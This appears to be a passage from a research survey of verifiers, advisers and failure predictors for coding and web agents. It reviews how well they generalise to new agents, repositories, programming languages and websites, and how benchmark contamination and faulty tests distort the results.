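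| Task sources | Best@32 (Flash / Max) | Calibration error (Flash / Max) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 61.2% / 71.8% | 0.076 / 0.048 |
| SWE-Gym | 58.8% / 71.4% | 0.087 / 0.044 |
| SWE-smith | 58.4% / 70.0% | 0.033 / 0.039 |
| SWE-Gym + SWE-smith | 60.2% / 72.0% | 0.034 / 0.035 |
| SWE-Gym + SWE-rebench | 61.0% / 71.2% | 0.087 / 0.039 |
| SWE-rebench + SWE-smith | 59.6% / 71.4% | 0.138 / 0.107 |
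| All three | 61.2% / 71.8% | 0.067 / 0.033 |

Training on SWE-rebench alone gave exactly the same selection results as training on all three collections together. SWE-rebench beat SWE-smith by 2.8 points on Flash and 1.8 on Max. This is the most likely of these differences to be real, and it suggests that the quality of a source matters more than the number of sources.

Shum and colleagues report that adding SWE-Gym and SWE-smith to SWE-rebench improves the verifier's calibration. Training on all three did improve it, but a verifier trained on SWE-rebench and SWE-smith was worse calibrated than one trained on either alone. Their better reason for mixing datasets is that no single one supplies enough trajectories.

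The composition of the data also seems to affect selection less than it affects other measures. Two of their earlier verifiers were each trained on 20,000 trajectories. One training set had mixed policies and sources and twice as many successes as failures, while the other had only off-policy attempts at SWE-rebench tasks and four times as many failures as successes. The verifiers' selection gains were 4.7 and 4.5 points, although their AUCs differed by 0.095.

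None of these comparisons shows whether training a verifier on several policies helps it judge a new one, because the mixed training data always included the policy being judged.

### Training an adviser on one agent or two

Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of that idea in *Steer, Don't Solve*. They trained small models to advise a coding agent while it works, instead of ranking its finished attempts. Every five or ten steps, the adviser reads the task and the trajectory so far. It checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem, and writes a sentence or two of guidance without commands or code. The agent then continues with the advice in its context. Late in the attempt, the adviser also receives a reminder to recommend submitting before the 150-step limit.

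Claude Opus 4.6 wrote advice on agents' attempts at up to 500 tasks, and Qwen3 advisers with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to imitate that advice. This training requires no labels of success or failure because the advisers learn from Claude's advice on both successful and failed attempts.

To see whether the choice of agent mattered, Gandhi and colleagues trained advisers on attempts by CWM, by Qwen3-Next-80B or by both. They tested the 8-billion-parameter advisers on two agents:

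| Adviser trained on attempts by | Qwen3-Next-80B solves | Qwen3-32B solves |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 20.0% | 8.8% |
| CWM | 23.6% (+3.6) | 11.4% (+2.6) |
| Qwen3-Next | 26.2% (+6.2) | 10.6% (+1.8) |
| Both | 25.2% (+5.2) | 13.8% (+5.0) |

(One passage names Qwen3-8B as the source of the Qwen-only attempts. The appendix names Qwen3-Next as the agent added to CWM, so this is probably a slip.)

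An adviser trained only on CWM's attempts helped two agents that were absent from its training data. Qwen3-Next gained most from an adviser trained on its own attempts. Qwen3-32B was absent from all three training sets, so its result is more relevant to a developer who expects a new agent. It gained 2.6 or 1.8 points with an adviser trained on one agent's attempts, depending on the agent, and 5.0 points with one trained on both agents' attempts.

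This suggests that training on data from a second agent helps the adviser generalise, but the combined set is also about twice the size of the CWM-only set, which has 4,532 examples. The benefit nearly disappears with the smaller adviser. Training it on data from both agents instead of Qwen alone raised the gain on Qwen3-32B from 2.0 to 2.6 points but lowered the gain on Qwen3-Next from 4.6 to 4.2.

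The main results cover six agents, all in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. The 4-billion-parameter adviser in this table also had a second round of training, in which it learned to prefer advice that a language model judged correct and clear:

| Agent | No adviser | Untrained 4B adviser | Trained 4B adviser | Trained 8B adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
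| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% | 29.4% |

Each result reported with an adviser is the better of the results from two settings, advice every five steps or every ten. If the settings were equally good and chance typically moved each result by 1.4 points, picking the better one would add about 0.8 points. That is too little to explain gains of 5.6 to 16.0 points. The comparison of training agents used advice every five steps throughout, so it doesn't have this problem.

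Some of the gain comes from the model submitting a patch more often, which has little to do with judging work. Without an adviser, GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch in only 36% of its attempts. Even the untrained adviser raised that to 70% and increased the share of tasks solved by 8.2 points. For GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, the untrained adviser reduced the share of tasks solved by 3.6 points, while the trained adviser increased it by 14.4 points.

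Only Qwen3-Next supplied training attempts, and its gain was the second smallest of the six, so familiarity with the agent was not the most important factor. But advising an unfamiliar agent is probably easier than ranking its patches. Many of the errors that advice addresses, such as loops and forgotten submissions, look alike in most agents. An agent can also ignore bad advice, whereas one false high score decides which patch a verifier selects. None of the six agents solved more than 22% of tasks without advice, so their mistakes were probably cruder than those of the strong policies on which old verifiers failed.

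### A cheap filter for each policy

A developer can build a small filter for each policy instead of training one verifier for many. Han and colleagues' LatentSift builds such a filter using the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes and generates text. The policy already computes them, so the filter doesn't need another language model to process the trajectory again.

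For each policy, they stored the states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed trajectories collected while the policy was in training. They kept separate records for the policy's reasoning, its tool calls and the environment's responses. At each step t of a new attempt, and for each of these three channels, the filter finds the nearest stored state from a success and the nearest from a failure, then computes

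margin = distance to the nearest failure − distance to the nearest success

A positive margin means the step looks more like past successes. The filter averages the margins over the attempt with weight t, so later steps count more. It then ranks the attempts at the same task from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) in each channel. An attempt's distance score is its lowest rank across the channels. For example, an attempt that ranks 1.0 on reasoning, 0.8 on tool calls and 0.2 on the environment's responses scores 0.2.

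A simple linear model trained on the same trajectories also ranks the attempts. The filter averages the two rankings and keeps the better half. Tests and an ordinary verifier then make the final choice, so LatentSift leaves the verifier fewer attempts to evaluate.

The filter's main benefit is reducing the tokens used for verification, by 49% to 62% with 16 attempts per task. Compared with using the agent's own verifier as the filter, the share of tasks solved rose by 0.8 points on DeepSWE and 1.2 on the larger R2E-Gym agent, stayed the same on CWM, and fell by 0.3 on a smaller R2E-Gym agent. With four attempts per task, LatentSift was about half a point worse on the three larger agents. On the larger R2E-Gym agent, it was also only 0.13 points better than keeping the attempts with the fewest steps.

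Han and colleagues found stored failures more useful than stored successes. Using only the distance to failures lowered results by 0.2 and 0.4 points on the two agents they tested, while using only the distance to successes lowered them by 2.0 and 3.6 points. This is convenient for a developer with a new agent, because failures are usually easier to collect.

The method works only for policies whose hidden states the developer can read, which rules out models available only through a company's servers. Han and colleagues built a new bank for each policy and didn't test one policy's bank on another. Such reuse would probably fail because different models' hidden states don't share a coordinate system. LatentSift therefore handles a new policy by rebuilding the filter, which takes a few thousand labelled trajectories each time.

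### Adjusting an old verifier with a few labels

A developer with a new agent can often label a hundred attempts but not thousands. A search found no 2026 study that updates a trajectory verifier with so few labels and measures whether it then selects better attempts; the closest work is on calibration.

*EarlyEval* (2026) describes a model that predicts an attempt's outcome before the attempt finishes, so that an evaluator can stop early and save money. The paper trains the predictor on attempts by every agent except one, then tests it on the left-out agent. Some tests also remove all training attempts that share the left-out agent's model, and others remove all that share its scaffold.

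*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) applied the same design to 4,989 SWE-bench Verified attempts by ten models. The audit covers the moments when the predictor was confident enough to stop an attempt. At those moments, the predictor overstated the chance of success by 1.9 percentage points on average and the chance of failure by 10.6.

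Cao then corrected the predictions for the new agent's success rate:

new odds = predicted odds × (new agent's odds of success / training agents' odds of success)

If the training agents succeed 60% of the time and the new agent succeeds 40% of the time, the correction factor for the odds of success is 0.67/1.5 = 0.44. A predicted 95% chance of success (odds of 19) then becomes 89% (odds of 8.4). The correction for predicted odds of failure uses the inverse factor.

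This reduced the average error on predicted failures from 10.6 points to 4.2 but hardly changed the error on predicted successes. Large errors remained for some agents. GPT-5 mini succeeded in only 78% of the attempts that the predictor had stopped as near-certain successes, and the correction still left an error of 14 points. Predicted failures by Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still had errors of 10 to 11 points, though these figures come from only 61 and 41 attempts. When Cao retrained the predictor on different sets of eight agents, the errors for GPT-5 mini and Opus 4.6 persisted. A single correction per agent can't fix such cases, where the same visible signs seem to go with a different chance of success.

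Cao computed each agent's success rate from all its attempts, but a developer would have to estimate it. With 50 labelled attempts at different tasks and a true rate of 60%, the estimate would typically be off by 7 points, which changes the odds by about a quarter to a third. That is accurate enough to remove a large mismatch. But the correction, like any correction for label shift, can't improve the choice among attempts at one task.

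A small model with more than one adjustable number could change how trajectories are ranked. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) summarised each trajectory in 48 numbers, computed from the probabilities the policy gave its own words, and fitted a linear model to predict success. On a set of factual questions, with 100 to 400 labelled trajectories, the linear model's errors were lower and varied less than those of neural networks and other more flexible models. This suggests that a few hundred labels are enough to fit a simple correction.

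The linear model's calibration advantage over temperature scaling, a much simpler method that adjusts a model's confidence with one fitted number, varied between question sets. The linear model had a calibration error of 0.068 on the factual questions, compared with 0.071 for temperature scaling. On difficult science questions, the errors were 0.102 and 0.139. The linear model also had the higher AUC on both sets, but these AUCs pool different questions and don't show that it can choose among several attempts at the same question. It also needs the policy's token probabilities, which not every provider supplies.

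### Comparing the strategies

| Strategy | Data needed | Cost | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trajectories | About 20,000 to 25,000 with test labels | Mostly the cost of running agents; training on 100,000 took Shum and colleagues about 20 hours on four H100 nodes | More reliable selection from many attempts; beyond 25,000, mainly better calibration |
| Mixed policies | Attempts by at least two policies | Access to a second policy | 5 points over outside models' data for Pan and colleagues, but with three times the data; +1.0 and −0.8 points over on-policy data for Shum and colleagues |
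| Mixed task sources | Several collections with working tests | Setting up more environments | No selection gain over SWE-rebench alone |
| A filter per policy | Han and colleagues used 2,766 labelled trajectories and their hidden states | Rebuilding for each policy; no extra language-model tokens | −0.3 to +1.2 points with 16 attempts; 49% to 62% fewer verification tokens |
| Correcting for the success rate | Perhaps 50 to 100 labelled attempts | Very low | Better calibration on average in Cao's audit; no change in ranking within a task |

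More data is the best-supported first step for a verifier trained on only a few thousand trajectories. A balanced set of 25,000 trajectories needs 12,500 successes, which would take 62,500 attempts by an agent that succeeds 20% of the time. An attempt by Qwen3-Next costs about $0.08 by Gandhi and colleagues' figures, so the total would be about $5,000. Pan and colleagues gave a cost of a dollar or more per task for the frontier models of 2024, and at that price the same number of attempts would cost at least $62,500. The rubric labels from the previous section are another option, since they extract more from trajectories that a developer already has.

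Using the cheaper agent's attempts as training data is worthwhile only if the verifier can learn from them to recognise the new agent's failures. The Claude-only result suggests that it can when the two agents are about equally strong. No experiment here trains a verifier on many attempts by a weak agent and then tests it on attempts by a much stronger one.

Before retraining, a developer can measure the old verifier's selection gain on the new agent. This needs several labelled attempts at each task, because only tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail are informative. With 30 such tasks, chance typically moves the result by up to 9 points in either direction, so a trial this small will detect that a verifier has become useless or harmful only if its earlier gain on such tasks was large. With 150 such tasks, the typical error falls to about 4 points.

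## Tests on unseen repositories, task sources and programming languages

A developer can also use the same agent on new code, sometimes in a new programming language. How much a published result shows about this case depends on how the researchers separated training data from test data.

### Three ways to split the data

Suppose researchers have many labelled trajectories, with several attempts at each issue and many issues from each repository. They can set aside test data in three ways:

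| Unit set aside | What the training data still contains | What the verifier can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | Other attempts at the same issue | The issue's difficulty, its correct fix and the common wrong ones |
| Issues | Other issues from the same repository | The repository's success rate, layout, test commands and typical bugs |
| Repositories | Only other repositories | General signs of good and bad work, and the habits of the policy and scaffold if these stay the same |

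If an issue has eight attempts and a random fifth of all attempts go into the test set, almost every test attempt will have other attempts at the same issue in the training data. A verifier could then do well by memorising what a working patch for that issue looks like. *From Codebase to Culprit (C2C)* (2026), a paper on locating the line of code that causes a bug, avoids this by putting all the examples from one issue in the same set. But it deliberately spreads each repository across the training and test sets, so its test does not cover new repositories. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recommends splitting by repository, by date and by the system that wrote the patch.

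If the data is split by issue, the same repositories can appear in training and test, and a verifier can then have a good AUC without being able to pick the better attempt at an issue. For example, if two repositories have equally many attempts, and 70% succeed in one and 30% in the other, a verifier that scores attempts only by their repository has an AUC of 0.70. A random success scores higher than a random failure 49% of the time and ties with it 42% of the time, and ties count as half. The verifier's selection gain is zero, because all attempts at one issue come from the same repository and get the same score. A fall in AUC on new repositories may therefore reflect only the loss of this cue, which doesn't help to choose between patches for the same issue.

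In vulnerability repair, a related field, results can depend heavily on how the data is split. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) tests repair models under a random split and a repository-level split. On unseen repositories, the share of repairs that exactly matched the reference fell by 88% to 90%, while CodeBLEU, which gives credit for partial similarity, fell by 21% to 30%. The paper concludes that the models had mainly overfitted to wording specific to each repository. A verifier would probably lose less, because memorization helps much more with reproducing a fix word for word than with judging one.

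### New repositories without a familiar comparison

Pan and colleagues kept SWE-Gym's 11 repositories separate from SWE-bench's 12, so every SWE-bench result for their verifier is a test on unseen repositories. The verifier's gain of about 11 points on SWE-bench shows that at least some of what it learned from pandas, moto and the other training repositories was useful on new ones.

Pan and colleagues did not measure the verifier's selection gain on new issues from the 11 training repositories, so this result does not show how much of that gain was lost by changing repositories. If the gain had been 12 points, almost none of it would have been lost, whereas if it had been 20, nearly half would have been. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because models solve fewer SWE-Gym tasks than SWE-bench tasks, and the success rate affects how much selection can help.

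A crossed experiment would solve this problem. Researchers would split a collection of repositories in half, train one verifier on each half with the same amount of data, and test both verifiers on new issues from both halves. Subtracting the average score on unfamiliar repositories from the average score on familiar ones would cancel any difference in difficulty between the halves or in quality between the verifiers. A search found no trajectory verifier tested this way.

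*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) comes fairly close, though it trains a model to write code, not to judge trajectories. It uses five repositories only for training and six only for testing, and splits the largest between the two. Of the 109 test tasks for writing code, 47 come from the split repository and 62 from unseen ones. With groups this small, chance would typically produce a gap of up to 10 percentage points between their success rates. The 47 tasks also all come from a single web framework, so any peculiarity of that framework would look like an effect of having trained on the repository.

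Splitting SWE-bench Verified by repository poses a similar difficulty, because Django supplies 231 of its 500 tasks. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) divided the benchmark into training and test sets that shared no repositories except one very large one, presumably Django, which has too many tasks to fit into one of the paper's 200-task test sets.

Django's share also limits what the benchmark can show about repositories in general. A standard way to count how many equally large groups a sample is worth is

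effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

Django's share is 0.46. Even if the other eleven repositories split the remainder equally, the effective number of repositories would be 1/(0.213 + 0.026), or about 4.2. A verifier that happened to suit Django would appear to work well on new repositories.

### SWE-CRITIX and its three task sources

Hu and Chong's SWE-CRITIX is a much larger test, with 43,445 trajectories, but it tests only on new issues, with a policy and scaffold the verifier had already seen. They held out 20% of the issues, so the verifier could have seen other issues from the same repositories. They dropped trajectories that exceeded 64,000 tokens or contained no patch.

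The 30-billion-parameter verifier was trained in two stages. In the first, GPT-5.5 compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue and explained the difference, and the verifier learned to write such explanations for single attempts. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded the verifier whenever its verdict agreed with the tests. Its accuracy rose from 57% before training to 66% after the first stage and 78% after the second.

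About 66% of the test trajectories are successes, so always answering "success" would match the verifier's accuracy after the first stage. The untrained model scored lower, partly because many of its answers did not follow the required format. The useful improvement is therefore about 12 percentage points over always answering "success", not 21 over the untrained model.

The results differ greatly between the three task sources. The last column, calculated from Hu and Chong's counts, gives the factor by which the verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds of success:

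| Source | Always answering "success" | Verifier's accuracy | Successes recognised | Failures recognised | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 68% | 62% | 67% | 52% | 1.4 |
| SWE-rebench | 65% | 78% | 79% | 77% | 3.4 |
| SWE-smith | 66% | 82% | 92% | 61% | 2.3 |

On R2E-Gym, the verifier was less accurate than giving every attempt the same verdict would have been. Its verdicts were still slightly informative, because it accepted 67% of the successes and 48% of the failures. The verifier was most accurate on SWE-smith, but its acceptance is stronger evidence of success on SWE-rebench. It accepted SWE-smith attempts more readily, which raised its accuracy there because two-thirds of them succeeded.

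Hu and Chong suggest that the verifier did worse on R2E-Gym because that source supplied less data. If the random split was even, about 7,500 failed attempts from R2E-Gym remained for training, compared with 16,400 from SWE-rebench and 34,900 from SWE-smith. With successes and failures weighted equally, accuracy was 60% on R2E-Gym, 78% on SWE-rebench and 76% on SWE-smith. Accuracy was therefore 18 points higher on SWE-rebench, which had about twice as much data as R2E-Gym, but no higher again on SWE-smith, which had about twice as much as SWE-rebench. Learning could level off that abruptly, but other explanations seem at least as likely.

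One possibility is that R2E-Gym's labels are harder to predict from a trajectory. R2E-Gym generates its tasks procedurally, and if its tests check details that the issue description leaves out, the verifier can't determine whether an attempt satisfied them. Another possibility is that issues in SWE-rebench and SWE-smith vary more in difficulty than R2E-Gym's, so the verifier could gain accuracy just by distinguishing easy issues from hard ones. Hu and Chong could check this by comparing scores among attempts at the same issue, since their collection averages about five attempts per issue.

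These results don't cover unseen task sources, because all three sources were in the training data. Retraining without R2E-Gym and then testing on it would be more informative. The single-source verifiers that Shum and colleagues trained, described in the previous section, come closer to such a test because each judged attempts at another benchmark's tasks.

### From Python to other languages

Zeng and colleagues tested verifiers on 276 attempts at tasks from Multi-SWE-bench Flash as well as on the 500 SWE-bench Verified attempts described earlier. Multi-SWE-bench covers seven programming languages, according to *SWE-rebench V2* (2026). Both sets contain equal numbers of successes and failures, and half of the trajectories come from SWE-agent and half from OpenHands. The last column, calculated from Zeng and colleagues' results, shows how much of each judge's advantage over guessing (its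 AUC minus 0.5) disappeared:

| Judge | AUC, SWE-bench Verified | AUC, Multi-SWE-bench Flash | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym verifier | 0.610 | 0.537 | 66% |
| R2E-Gym verifier | 0.643 | 0.551 | 64% |
| DeepSWE verifier | 0.667 | 0.629 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, untrained for the task | 0.694 | 0.585 | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5, untrained for the task | 0.707 | 0.639 | 33% |
| GLM-5, untrained for the task | 0.732 | 0.625 | 46% |
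| GPT-5.4, untrained for the task | 0.759 | 0.595 | 63% |

The first three verifiers learned from Python tasks, so it would be natural to blame their decline on the new languages. But the four general models, which had no training as verifiers in any language, declined just as much. The average loss is 51% for the three verifiers and 50% for the general models. The attempts on the second benchmark therefore seem to be harder to judge for almost anyone, and training a verifier only on Python seems to have added little to the problem. This is a rough estimate, because with 276 attempts chance alone typically moves an AUC by about 0.03. (The rubric-supervised OpenHands verifier was close to guessing on the second set too, at 0.522.)

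The general models, like Zeng and colleagues' own verifier, could read the reference fix. Their higher AUCs are therefore much weaker evidence for replacing a released verifier with a general model than they appear. Even with the fix to compare against, GPT-5.4 reached an AUC of only 0.595 on the multilingual attempts.

Zeng and colleagues' verifier was trained on attempts in several languages. Its AUC fell from 0.810 to 0.721, a loss of 29% of its advantage over chance. They then used it to select the best 4,000 of 16,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-rebench V2, a source absent from its training data, and trained an agent on them. The agent solved 47.7% of SWE-bench Multilingual and 35.3% of SWE-bench Pro, compared with 44.3% and 32.0% when trained on 4,000 random attempts. This suggests that the verifier's scores were useful on the new source. But the two benchmarks tested only the trained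 agent, and the verifier did not rank any attempts at their tasks.

Gandhi and colleagues trained their advising model only on Python attempts, then tested it on other languages. In their results table, which covers 300 tasks in nine languages, advice from the 8-billion-parameter model raised Qwen3-Next-80B's success rate from 9.7% to 11.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 1.3% to 3.3%. The paper's introduction instead reports gains of 2.6 to 3.6 points on seven languages. The paper calls the benchmark Multi-SWE-Bench, but the task and language counts in the table match those of SWE-bench Multilingual, which *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes as 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine languages.

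Each two-point gain is six tasks. If the advice had helped an agent solve six more tasks without causing it to fail any others, a difference that large in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The advice probably also made the agent fail some tasks it would otherwise have solved, which would weaken the evidence. Both agents improved by the same amount, which is somewhat reassuring.

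On SWE-bench Verified, the same adviser had raised the two agents' success rates by 5.2 and 5.0 points. The new languages may not explain the whole difference, because the multilingual test also changed the repositories. The Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from the same repositories as Gandhi and colleagues' training tasks, though the issues were different. Both agents also solved far fewer of the multilingual tasks without advice, so they may have been less able to act on good advice.

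### What dependence on SWE-bench Verified does to the evidence

Most of the selection results for coding verifiers come from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen some of its problems and solutions in training. It also reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions.

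Pan and colleagues excluded SWE-bench's repositories from the verifier's training data, but its base model may already have seen them, including the real fixes. A verifier that recognises Django's actual fix has an advantage that it will not have on a company's private code. OpenAI's finding concerns frontier models, so it is unclear how far this contamination affects the smaller Qwen models behind most verifiers. Contamination of the policy could also matter, because an agent that remembers a fix may go straight to the right line, and the verifier may have learned to treat such directness as a sign of success.

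The faulty tests have a disproportionate effect on selection. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found that at least 82, about 16% of the benchmark, have tests that reject correct solutions. Wu and colleagues point out that OpenAI chose the 138 because models' results on them were inconsistent across repeated runs. Such tasks often have mixed outcomes, and only mixed-outcome tasks affect a selection gain. Suppose that 60 of 100 mixed-outcome tasks have faulty tests, that a verifier can do no better than guess which patches those tests will accept, and that it gains 30 points on the other 40 tasks. Its measured gain across all 100 would be only 12 points.

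Faulty tests could also make verifiers seem to get worse as policies improve. A stronger policy solves more of the properly tested tasks on every attempt, so a growing share of the remaining mixed-outcome tasks have faulty tests. This may have contributed to the older verifiers' failure on the Qwen3-Coder models, and it could explain why test-based selection also declined. It can't be the whole explanation, because SWE-RM still gained 7.6 points on the stronger of the two models.

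Tests can also accept incorrect patches. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, in which running all the available developer tests showed that 68 were incorrect. A verifier that correctly rejects one of these patches is marked wrong.

Another problem is tuning on tasks that are later used for testing. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small verifier on SWE-smith tasks to decide when an agent should consider alternative actions. They then chose the score threshold for the MiniMax-M2.7 agent on 202 SWE-bench Verified tasks and reported results on all 500, including those 202. The trained verifier raised the agent's success rate by 1.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the same model without training. That 0.2-point difference is small enough that tuning on some of the test tasks could have determined which version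 looked better.

When the benchmark stays fixed, a change in results can't come from new repositories. Yao and colleagues used SWE-RM to choose among eight attempts by two 2026 models in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. Compared with a random pick, this raised the solve rate by 3.0 points on Nemotron 3 Ultra and 3.1 on Qwen 3.6 27B. Shum and colleagues had measured gains of 7.6 to 11.6 points on the same tasks, but with 32 attempts and in OpenHands, which SWE-RM had seen in training. The smaller gains must come from the different models, scaffold or number of attempts. The rubric-supervised OpenHands verifier did slightly worse than random on Nemotron and 2.5 points worse on Qwen.

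Other benchmarks offer more variety. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, has 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, including a set from commercial codebases. According to OpenAI, frontier models' success rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which leaves a verifier less room to improve results by choosing among attempts. A search found no study that measures how well a trajectory verifier selects attempts on SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-bench-Live or private code when the test repositories are kept out of its training data. Such a study would best start with the commercial set, because the verifier's base model is less likely to have been trained on that code.

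## Tests of web-agent verifiers on unseen websites and agents

A new website changes a web agent's trajectory more than a new repository changes a coding agent's. Python repositories share a language, command-line tools and a format for error messages, while websites may share little except that they run in a browser. Web tasks also have no test suite to check whether the agent succeeded. Websites change over time, too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks on real websites, and found that 47% had become invalid or had outdated reference solutions.

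### What a web verifier reads

A web verifier reads the task, the agent's actions and some record of the pages, which can be accessibility trees, screenshots or both. It often reads the agent's reasoning too. Few verifiers read every page in full, because a long attempt can produce more than 100 screenshots. Some read only the last page, while others summarise how each page differs from the one before or select the most relevant screenshots.

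A verifier's verdict may not depend mainly on the pages, which are what changes most on a new site. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini judged web trajectories. Of the trajectories it accepted, 64.5% were real successes when it saw a screenshot of the last page, and 60.7% were when it saw only the actions and reasoning.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for agents that use websites, desktop software and phone apps. Showing judges a different selection of screenshots changed their accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the agent's reasoning and the text of its actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, and by several times that on the web. In about two-thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an incomplete task, as one would expect if they believed the agent's closing summary.

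These judges were general models that had not been trained as verifiers. If trained verifiers also rely mainly on the agent's text, a new agent could hurt their performance more than a new website would.

### New websites

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of new websites. It collected 2,183 trajectories by five models on two benchmarks: WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on self-hosted websites, and Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live ones. Its predictor, a logistic regression on 49 numbers, estimates at each step whether the attempt will fail. Thirty-one of the numbers describe the agent's behaviour so far, such as repeated actions, loops and errors. The other 18 measure how much the agent's plans vary when it is prompted ten times for the same next step.

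They sorted the websites into five categories, such as e-commerce, health services and travel. For each category, they compared a predictor trained on that category with one trained on the other four, using the same number of trajectories for both. The average difference in AUC was 0.0005, so data from other categories was about as useful as data from the same category.

Struggling agents thus seem to show much the same signs on shopping and travel sites. But the predictor never reads page content, so it avoids most of what changes between sites. A language model that reads the pages could lose more performance on new sites. The training and test attempts also came from the same five models.

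Web-Shepherd, the step verifier described earlier, does read them. To train it, Kim and colleagues chose 50 websites from Mind2Web's training data. Annotators wrote tasks for these sites and recorded how to complete them, yielding 851 tasks and 9,473 correct actions. Language models supplied 30,960 wrong actions for the same situations. The figure of 40,000 given earlier counts both correct and wrong actions. GPT-4o wrote the training checklists from the instructions and the recorded solutions. Training took only about 16 GPU-hours.

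The benchmark has 776 steps from 220 tasks. Each step offers one correct action and four wrong ones, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. The Mind2Web steps come in three groups, which *From Imitation to Discrimination* (2026) describes as increasingly unfamiliar: new tasks on familiar websites, new websites in familiar domains, and websites in new domains. A fourth group comes from WebArena, whose sites were absent from the training data. The table gives the share of steps at which each verifier scored the correct action highest, using text input only:

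| Verifier | New tasks | New websites | New domains | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd 8B, reference checklist | 82.4% | 80.4% | 85.9% | 95.7% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B, its own checklist | 80.3% | 76.4% | 76.7% | 94.2% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B, reference checklist | 80.3% | 79.7% | 79.1% | 85.5% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B, its own checklist | 75.4% | 74.3% | 75.3% | 89.9% |
| Average of five general models, reference checklist | 38.2% | 41.1% | 39.5% | 39.4% |

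The rows with its own checklists matter most to a developer, because a new task comes without a reference checklist. In those rows, the larger model lost 3.9 points on new websites and 3.6 on new domains, and the smaller one lost at most about one point. The first two groups have only about 140 and 150 steps, so chance typically moves the difference between them by about five points. The results are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of ten points. The general models did about equally well on all four groups, so easier steps probably didn't hide a large loss.

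A small loss per step can add up over a task. With its own checklists, the larger model chose correctly at every step in 50.0% of the 40 new tasks but only 38.5% of the 39 tasks on new websites. These figures are even less certain because they cover so few tasks.

The "familiar" websites may also have been less familiar than that label implies, because Kim and colleagues used only some of Mind2Web's training sites, and their annotators worked on the live sites about two years after Mind2Web had saved its pages. If so, the measured loss is too small. Scores on WebArena were high although all its websites were new, which shows how much factors other than familiarity can affect the result. They may have been high because Kim and colleagues recorded the correct actions for WebArena themselves, as they did for the training data, whereas Mind2Web came with its own.

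### Does the checklist carry knowledge of the site?

In normal use, a checklist can't supply much of the site-specific knowledge that the verifier's weights would otherwise need, so it is unlikely to explain why new websites hurt performance so little. Web-Shepherd generates the checklist from the instruction alone, so the list describes what the task requires and not how the site works. The verifier gets its information about the site from the page it is shown at each step. Any site details in the checklist are guesses. Kim and colleagues found that one of the most common errors was a checklist that assumed a filter on a site that had none.

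A reference checklist could supply knowledge that Web-Shepherd's weights lack, particularly if GPT-4o wrote it while seeing a recorded solution, as it did for training. Replacing the reference with Web-Shepherd's own checklist lowered the larger model's score by 2.1 points on new tasks, 4.0 on new websites and 9.2 on new domains. We would expect the loss to grow in this way if the reference supplied missing knowledge, but the smaller model shows no such trend, with losses of 4.9, 5.4 and 3.8 points. GPT-4o, which had no special training on the "familiar" sites, also lost more on new websites (19.6 points) and new domains (14.4) than on new tasks (7.1), so the trend may come from the tasks in each group.

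The evidence that a checklist improves a model's judgments is much clearer. On new websites, the reference checklist raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26.4% to 52.0%. Kim and colleagues also trained a version of the smaller model only to score the correct action above a wrong one. This version made little use of the checklist and did worse, especially on WebArena.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy for invented site features. Its Universal Verifier is GPT-5.2 with long instructions and no training on trajectories. The verifier writes a list of criteria before it sees the attempt, but marks some as conditional. For example, a user might ask for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if organic are unavailable. The verifier decides which criterion applies only after it has seen what the shop offered.

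Written instructions can overfit too, but there is little sign of it in the verifier by Rosset and colleagues. They refined its instructions over 32 experiments on 140 attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent. The verifier's agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.64 on those attempts and 0.58 on 106 attempts by the same agent at Online-Mind2Web tasks. The second figure is about as high as the agreement among the human annotators of that set (0.53 to 0.57).

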